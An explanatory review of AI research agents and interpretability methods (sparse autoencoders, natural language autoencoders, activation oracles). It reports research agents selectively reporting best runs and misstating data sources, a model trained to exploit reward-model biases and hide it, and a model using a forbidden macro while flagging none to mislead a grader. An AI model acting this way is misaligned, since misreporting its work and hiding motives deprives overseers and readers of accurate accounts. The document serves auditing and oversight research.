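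A paper that reports a score of 73.1% can contain the same method, table and discussion whether the agent ran one experiment or ten. If it ran ten and reported only the best, the discussion will probably attribute the score to some feature of the winning method. That would be an overfitted explanation, because the method won by luck. Readers could see this from the nine lower scores, but they aren't in the paper.

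Such mistakes can also compound before the agent starts writing. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements actually beat the best result so far in that run, yet later experiments built on 91% of them. In a set of chip-design tasks, the figures were 29% and 52%. The agents' judgement hardly helped in those tasks, because 20% of the results they read as no improvement were also real advances.

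Luo and colleagues measured how much the missing material matters to a reviewer. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They planted some faults themselves, including leakage, which neither agent had committed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then looked for the fault, first with only the paper and then with the paper, trace and code. Both times it also received the task description and a list of signs to look for.

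| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught with trace and code | False alarms, trace and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection of the best result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Gemini's verdicts were right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about as often as a coin toss, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the trace and code. Selection of the best result remained the hardest fault to catch, although Gemini caught twice as many cases with the added material, with almost no increase in false alarms. The printed prompt for that fault ends with a question about data leakage instead, so a corrected prompt might do better. Luo and colleagues added the trace and code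 together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A journal would probably receive a smaller share of faulty papers than the 50% in this experiment. If 100 of 1,000 submissions had a fault, this reviewer, given the traces, would catch about 78 of them but also flag 270 sound papers, so only 22% of its warnings would be right. Given only the papers, about 11% would be right. These warnings can help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but they aren't accurate enough to justify rejecting a paper.

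Journals can't rely on AI reviewers that see only the paper, because such reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in an experiment reported in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

### Claims of fabrication and the developers' replies

Nihar Shah presented the findings at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May 2026 and described them more strongly than the written study does. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. They also repeated an experiment and reported only the best outcome. Shah said the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing to track down" and that the people using these tools could miss it.

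The fabrication charge seems to refer at least partly to the substituted data. Undark (2026) reports that both systems apparently invented datasets but stated in the final report that they had used the original one. Such a paper would mislead readers about where its numbers came from, whatever the agent's reason. But the written study doesn't show that agents invented data to rescue failed experiments. In its log, Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason for one synthetic dataset, and the resulting score of 66% was below the 70% ceiling.

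Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and added that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-developed The AI Scientist v2, said that its developers do not advocate publishing its output as is. This is fair advice to users, but an overseer who reads only the paper would do little better than Gemini did. NDTV also points out that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step.

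### Whether journals should require traces

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the full trace and code for every paper an autonomous agent produces. Their evidence comes from two systems running on models from 2025 or earlier, but audits of newer agents also find many faults.

Lee and colleagues used code and logs to check the integrity of the 135 follow-up papers described earlier, and 114 failed. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; in 68, the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed; and in 23, the agent used held-out data during development. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for caution about its own result.

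An auditor needs to know which run produced each number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

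They built a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. It certified 85 claims, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of them. It could certify only about a quarter of the claims it examined, but most of the others were traceable too. A failure to certify a number is therefore not evidence of misconduct.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which a trace revealed that agents had run many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. After the investigator removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

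Such audits seem to need only modest computing time. Lee and colleagues took about 63 hours, or roughly 28 minutes per paper, to evaluate papers that had taken 1,943 hours to produce. That doesn't include the time people would spend investigating warnings. The verdicts also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another model and different software, twice as many passed.

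Incomplete records are a bigger problem. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of files or records that the instructions explicitly required, such as a plan written before the evaluation or a log for each training run. A journal could automatically reject incomplete submissions, but at first it might have to reject nearly every paper it received.

A dishonest author could also edit the trace. Luo and colleagues did this when they planted leaks, changing both the code and the logs so that the two matched. Even an unedited trace may cover only one of many attempts. An author or laboratory could run the whole agent ten times and submit only the best paper, with its complete and accurate trace. The reported score would be just as inflated as when a single agent tries ten methods, but the journal would not receive the traces of the other nine runs.

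To catch selective reporting, a journal would need a record of runs that is outside the author's control. The public register that Bisht and colleagues propose would help if authors had to register each run before it started. A company that hosts the model could also confirm how many runs an account had made, but that count would miss runs made from other accounts or on a privately run open model.

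When Luo and colleagues made their proposal in 2025, journals and conferences mainly judged the final paper and only occasionally its code. It is unclear how much this has changed, but some researchers already publish this material voluntarily. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* includes all the prompts and outputs behind an AI-written paper accepted at the Agents4Science 2025 conference, and discloses that three other research ideas failed. Schmidgall later co-led the study of 936 agents sharing a server. As Maier reports, those agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, and the full archive is public.

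Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, holds scientists responsible for overseeing their agents, disclosing what the agents contributed and answering questions about the work. Scientists can't answer questions about discarded runs unless they kept a record of those runs.

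## Interpretability labels for random networks

Even with a record of every run, readers could not tell whether an agent's method can find things that aren't there. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can check this unusually directly by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and applying the method again. One popular method uses language models to label parts of a network, and its labels for random networks often score about as well as its labels for trained ones.

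### From activating texts to a score

When a language model reads text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A single number in this list is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

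x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where x is the list of activations, each d is the direction belonging to one component, and each z is how active that component is. An encoder computes the z values, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, and a decoder stores the directions. Researchers train both parts to reproduce x accurately with few active components. Nothing in this objective requires a component to stand for a concept.

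An SAE can have tens of thousands of components, too many for people to label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a typical automated procedure, with GPT-4o-mini as both labeller and tester. Imagine a component that is most active on "the invoice is due on Friday", "rent falls due on the first" and "homework is due by noon". The labeller reads up to 15 such texts and writes the label "deadlines". The tester gets this label and 100 other texts, 50 that activate the component and 50 random texts that do not, and predicts which are which. If it picks out 46 of the activating texts and wrongly picks 2 of the others, it has classified 94 of the 100 texts correctly, and the label scores 0.94.

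The component may respond only to the word "due", in which case it would stay inactive on "the deadline is Friday" and the label would be too broad. But few random texts mention deadlines, so the score would barely drop. EleutherAI, an open research group that develops software for such labelling, warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of a label's precision. A better test would include texts about deadlines that don't activate the component.

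### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then did the same with three random versions of these models:

- In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
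- In another, they did this but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network.
- In a third, they used the weights the models had before any training.

They also ran a control with trained weights, in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. Two occurrences of the word "paper" would therefore have different vectors.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 components from each SAE and tested the labels. In the main test, it was given texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activate the component. The score was the probability that it rated a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Random versions of the smallest models scored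 lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results. Heap and colleagues also tried SAEs with far fewer components on the one-billion-parameter model. The smaller SAEs reproduced the activations much less accurately, but their label scores hardly changed.

Some labels for random networks are plainly confabulated. One component was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama's label described nouns for people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Another component responded to "trainers", whether these were tennis coaches, medical training devices or shoes. A third responded to "papers", and its label described the word as often referring to written documents, although one of the texts was about abrasive papers.

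### How a random network yields accurate labels

The label for "papers" would still predict activations well, because the component responds to that word. A random network has learned nothing about papers, but the word enters as the same vector each time and passes through the same random weights. The resulting activations are therefore similar, and the SAE can assign a component to them.

Random processing need not destroy such structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where D holds the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so the argument is only approximate. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks preserve this sparse structure and some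 that they amplify it, but they don't settle which matters more. The control supports the general account, since its scores fell to chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors, even though its weights were trained.

A label can therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. A researcher learns little from the label "Active on the word 'papers'" that they couldn't learn by reading the input.

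To look for more abstract components, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each component's activity spreads across different tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Unlike random networks, trained networks also had some components that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels, a difference that an average label score does not show.

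Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained networks. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

SAE researchers had made a similar point when the first version appeared in early 2025 under the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* cites Leo Gao, lead author of a well-known paper on scaling SAEs, who blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse on inspection. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023. Its researchers found many components for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but could not make much sense of the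 others. Heap and colleagues themselves cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. These replies defend SAEs well, but they don't make the label score any better as evidence.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead of the language model. Before that, they tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations with about 20 active features each. The test favored the SAEs because their settings matched the data, with 3,200 components and a target of 20 active ones.

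When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered very different shares of the true features. TopK recovered 43%, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reproduce much of the data while missing most of the true features.

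Making every feature equally common helped only TopK, which then recovered 99.9% of them. One of the other designs explained about 67% of the variance but found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately weakened versions. They used activations from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

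- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder can learn when to activate each component.
- The frozen encoder has random rules for which texts activate each component, apart from a threshold it can learn. Its decoder learns as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that may change only a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

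They then compared label scores with two other measures, probing and causal editing. For probing, they chose the component that best separated texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it classified them. For causal editing, they replaced the component values for one word with those for another. A good edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer about which language Parisians speak as French.

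The best handicapped version scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. The best handicapped version was picked separately for each measure, and no single version did that well on all three, as the results for one SAE design on Gemma show.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
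|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across both language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The handicapped versions therefore do not fully match them, but the gaps are uncomfortably small for measures that are supposed to show that features were learned. A known weakness of probing is that, with 73,728 components to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance.

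The label result is less damaging than it looks, because labels describe which texts activate a component, and the encoder determines that. The soft-frozen version, whose label scores came closest to the trained SAE's, has an encoder that is free to learn. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of the components in that version had label scores above 0.7.

Even the soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach about 0.6 with a given feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any component, but a direction can be useful without pointing that closely at a feature. When they raised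 the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows about 0.31 with a feature, probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores therefore depend fairly little on how much the directions can learn, though even the directions in this version are far from random.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the tests used to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It audits SAEBench, the standard set of these tests, and finds that two of the metrics should not be used at all and that the others are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from SAEBench, though neither is one of the two rejected metrics. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

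### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Its nominal task was to judge the people's emotions. The usual analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals were related to the task. The scientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, to demonstrate how easily this produces false positives.

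*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case where a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates, state their uncertainty, and test them against explicit alternatives. They should first specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error over those questions.

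For SAE labels, the permitted explanations are short descriptions that predict whether a component is active on a given text, and the error is the share of wrong predictions. The label "deadlines" had an error of 0.06. This error measures only how well the label predicts when the component is active, so a claim about what the network has learned needs other evidence.

The proposed test resembles Nusrat and Nusrat's comparison of Kosmos's genes with random genes, but it compares a trained network with random ones. With B random networks, the p-value is

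p = (1 + number that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

One demonstration in the paper used simple classifiers to detect whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing on every layer, but on no layer significantly better than on the same layer of 100 random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the random networks. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is in the words themselves and survives random processing. Comparing the results with guessing therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input.

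The choice of random network also matters. In another demonstration, classifiers estimated the locations of places from their names. The paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, to measure what those layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. If the whole network had been randomised for the comparison, information already in the embeddings would have appeared to come from the later layers.

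According to the paper, such tests need little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048 and many methods need no retraining. SAEs are an exception because each random network needs its own. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor to train each SAE, so training 20 on that processor would take about ten days.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

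A method can pass this test and still return just one of several explanations that fit the network's behaviour equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and the paper treats it as the deeper problem. Its example is a tiny network with an input of 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

To explain such behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the same output when they switch off the rest. Here either A or B alone is enough. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the circuit containing both units but gives no reason to choose A over B. The explanations differ only in what they predict when someone interferes with a unit. The table gives the output each predicts for an input of 0.

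| Explanation | No interference | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forcing each unit in turn identifies the right explanation, just as data beyond average returns could separate the three theories of why share issuers do badly. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. The paper recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one. A better measure of uncertainty for a single circuit would not show that another circuit does equally well.

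SAEs have a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 components, trained on activations from a Llama model, shared only 30% of their features. In a related experiment, EleutherAI found that many of the components without a counterpart were still interpretable. A language model could therefore write good labels for two quite different SAEs trained on the same network. Both SAEs might describe real patterns in the activations, but a good label can't establish that the network uses those particular components.

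Smaller SAEs are more stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of components that reappeared with a different random start fell from 91.8% in SAEs with 512 components to 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match of 93.3% for an SAE with only 15 components, trained five times. Broader findings can hold even when individual components don't reappear. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) repeated its main experiments with SAEs from three random starts and got nearly identical results, because it relied on each SAE's overall behaviour rather than the meaning of any one component.

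### Checking components against human annotations

Some newer metrics do detect a lack of training. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied the image models CLIP and DINOv2 without written labels. They used photographs in which people had already recorded attributes, such as whether a bird has a striped belly. For each attribute, they searched for up to three components that together were active on the images with that attribute, and scored the match.

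A match can still be accidental. If birds with striped bellies usually sit on branches, a component matched to "striped" might be responding to the branches. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a solid belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from solid to striped, the components matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first set minus the average change in the second. If the "striped" components switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and the "solid" ones switch off in 50, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

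This score fell to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Three older metrics were less reliable. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, another failed to distinguish them on the bird photographs, and the third rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

The paired images also exposed matches that were probably accidental. As Klotz and colleagues enlarged one type of SAE, its components matched the bird annotations increasingly well, up to 2,048 components, but its score on the paired images peaked early and then fell sharply. An SAE with more components has more chances to match the annotations by luck, which is a form of overfitting.

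The method depends on human annotations, so it can't assess a component for a concept that nobody annotated. These annotations are easier to make for birds' bellies than for abstract ideas in a language model. Klotz and colleagues also tested an untrained SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained networks. A random image network would probably still react when a solid belly becomes striped, because the pixels change. An SAE trained on that network might therefore score well above zero, but we would need to run the experiment to find out.

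## Text descriptions of a model's internal activity

An SAE label describes when one component of an activation is active and leaves out the rest. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a whole activation in several sentences. The method then checks whether a second model can rebuild the activation from those sentences alone. Anthropic, where the researchers work, has used NLAs in safety audits of its models.

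### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both built from copies of the model under study, which is called the target. Training works like this:

1. The target reads a text, and researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation takes the place of one word in that prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
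3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads the snippets but not the original text or activation, and outputs a list of numbers of the same length.
4. The closer these numbers are to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The reconstructor also learns from its error.

At first, the copies write nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a word. So before starting the loop above, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both copies on these guesses.

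The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training on Claude's guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the loop raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Reconstructing an activation from its description partly tests the description. If the verbalizer writes "a poem about a rabbit" for an activation from a tax form, the reconstructor should produce the wrong numbers. A description vague enough to suit every activation, like Forer's personality profile, would score about 0. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training goal doesn't require a description to be readable or to have any connection in meaning with the activation.

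### What the descriptions got right

The most convincing success concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It once replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data, though the search could easily have found none.

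Other evidence concerns whether a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

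Someone who read only the transcripts might produce a similar pattern, because benchmark questions are easy to recognize from their text. Such a reader might also reproduce another result, that rewriting the prompts to be more realistic never raised the rate. In a third, more informative experiment, researchers pushed the target's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly, even on evaluations where the model voiced no suspicion.

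### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to alter the target's activations. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the target's activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were garbled.

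This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second edit avoids that problem. The target's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and worked better than a random push. The behaviour is fragile, though, and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

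Both edits show that the reconstructor connects words with directions that affect the target's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because adding "mouse minus rabbit" might produce a mouse even if the target had never planned a rabbit. A useful control would edit a statement known to be false and check whether behaviour changes just as much.

### Auditing results and false statements

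In an auditing game, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Developers had trained the Haiku model on invented documents about the biases of reward models (programs that score answers during training), then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

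The verbalizer in this game began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned from the invented documents and could have drawn on its own memory. But a verbalizer that relied on memory alone should have mentioned reward models at either layer, and an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

NLA descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in Opus 4.6's descriptions with the text the target was processing. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about particular people or things, and 24% of claims about finer details. In the rabbit example, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

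On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm those themes by other methods.

These figures cover only claims about the input. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro in a script and added a flag indicating that it had used none. The NLA described reasoning about how to mislead a grader. Anyone can check the script for a macro, but there is no text to check the claim about the reasoning against, and claims of this kind may have a quite different error rate.

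### Starting from false statements

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, training should correct an NLA that starts with false ones. Researchers tested this in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and Anthropic's published code. They compared two NLAs that differed only in the guesses Claude wrote for the first stage. Claude guessed as well as it could for one NLA, while for the other it followed instructions to write nonsense that was loosely related to the text and false in every statement. For example, given a notice for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

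Claude Opus 4.8 scored the claims each NLA generated about 1,000 new texts. Because nobody knows the truth about the underlying computation, a claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text.

| Starting descriptions | FVE before the loop | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

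The second NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even the ordinary NLA produced fewer plausible claims as its reconstructions improved.

A false description can still let the reconstructor recover the activations correctly if it works as a code. For example, the verbalizer might write "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever the text is about Latin American crafts, and "Japanese pottery" whenever it is about baking. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it learns what each phrase stands for. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not a severe test of whether a description is true.

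Another, simpler reason may be that a few true words account for most of the score, so the rest of the description can be wrong without lowering it much. Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and another NLA that started from only the closing paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction barely got worse, so the information is not hidden in the exact wording. But these tests can't detect a code made of meanings, because a false statement about fishing villages keeps its topic when translated. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audited 1,517 claims from a published NLA, suggests replacing the reconstructor with an independent one. Conventions that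 the description writer and the original reconstructor developed together should then stop working.

Another experiment measured how little a false claim lowers a description's score. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an activation's own description always scored higher than descriptions of other activations. But when the rival was a fluent copy with one, two or four claims falsified, the true version won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing one token moved the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, a difference easily lost when the reconstruction already missed the real activation by 22 degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that a good reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

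The method was robust to useless additions. In one run, every starting description ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, and training removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its guesses. The share of descriptions mentioning the city fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so a remark that is the same for every activation wastes space. Training therefore removes uninformative text, including some falsehoods, but keeps falsehoods that help to tell activations apart.

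These results come from one small, older model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, yet its FVE was only 0.61. The 99.3% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often Anthropic's NLAs are wrong, but it does mean that nobody can infer their accuracy from the reconstruction score.

### Knowledge from the text or from the describer

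A true description can still be useless if it only repeats the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether descriptions contain anything a reader could not get from the input text and general knowledge. It studies two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and LIT trains a copy to answer questions about activations.

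A common test for such methods asks for related facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when it received the input text instead of activations. Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the text from the activations, and answers based on the recovered text were also right 64% of the time on average. Because both baselines matched LIT, success on this test is not evidence of insight into the target model.

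Li and colleagues then taught the target model facts about invented people that the describing model had never seen. When the facts followed stereotypes, such as a typical name for each country, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers.

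They also taught the fantasy facts to the describing model instead of the target. LIT then gave answers that matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, even though the target did not know them. Some of the matches were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

NLAs may do better. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. An NLA built for the original model has not learned which word each altered model hides, and subtraction should remove much of the information both models took from the input. The secret word was at least in the verbalizer's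 vocabulary, unlike the facts about fantasy people.

### Activation oracles and their confidence

An activation oracle resembles LIT. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" It usually answers even when it has little evidence, so in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell when its answers are reliable. Each target model hid one of 20 words. The oracles received only activations, and without those no method could be right more than one time in 20.

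Each confidence column below gives the chance that a random correct answer received a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Assigning confidences at random would give 0.50.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, choosing from the 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement among 20 answers | Confidence when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
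| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
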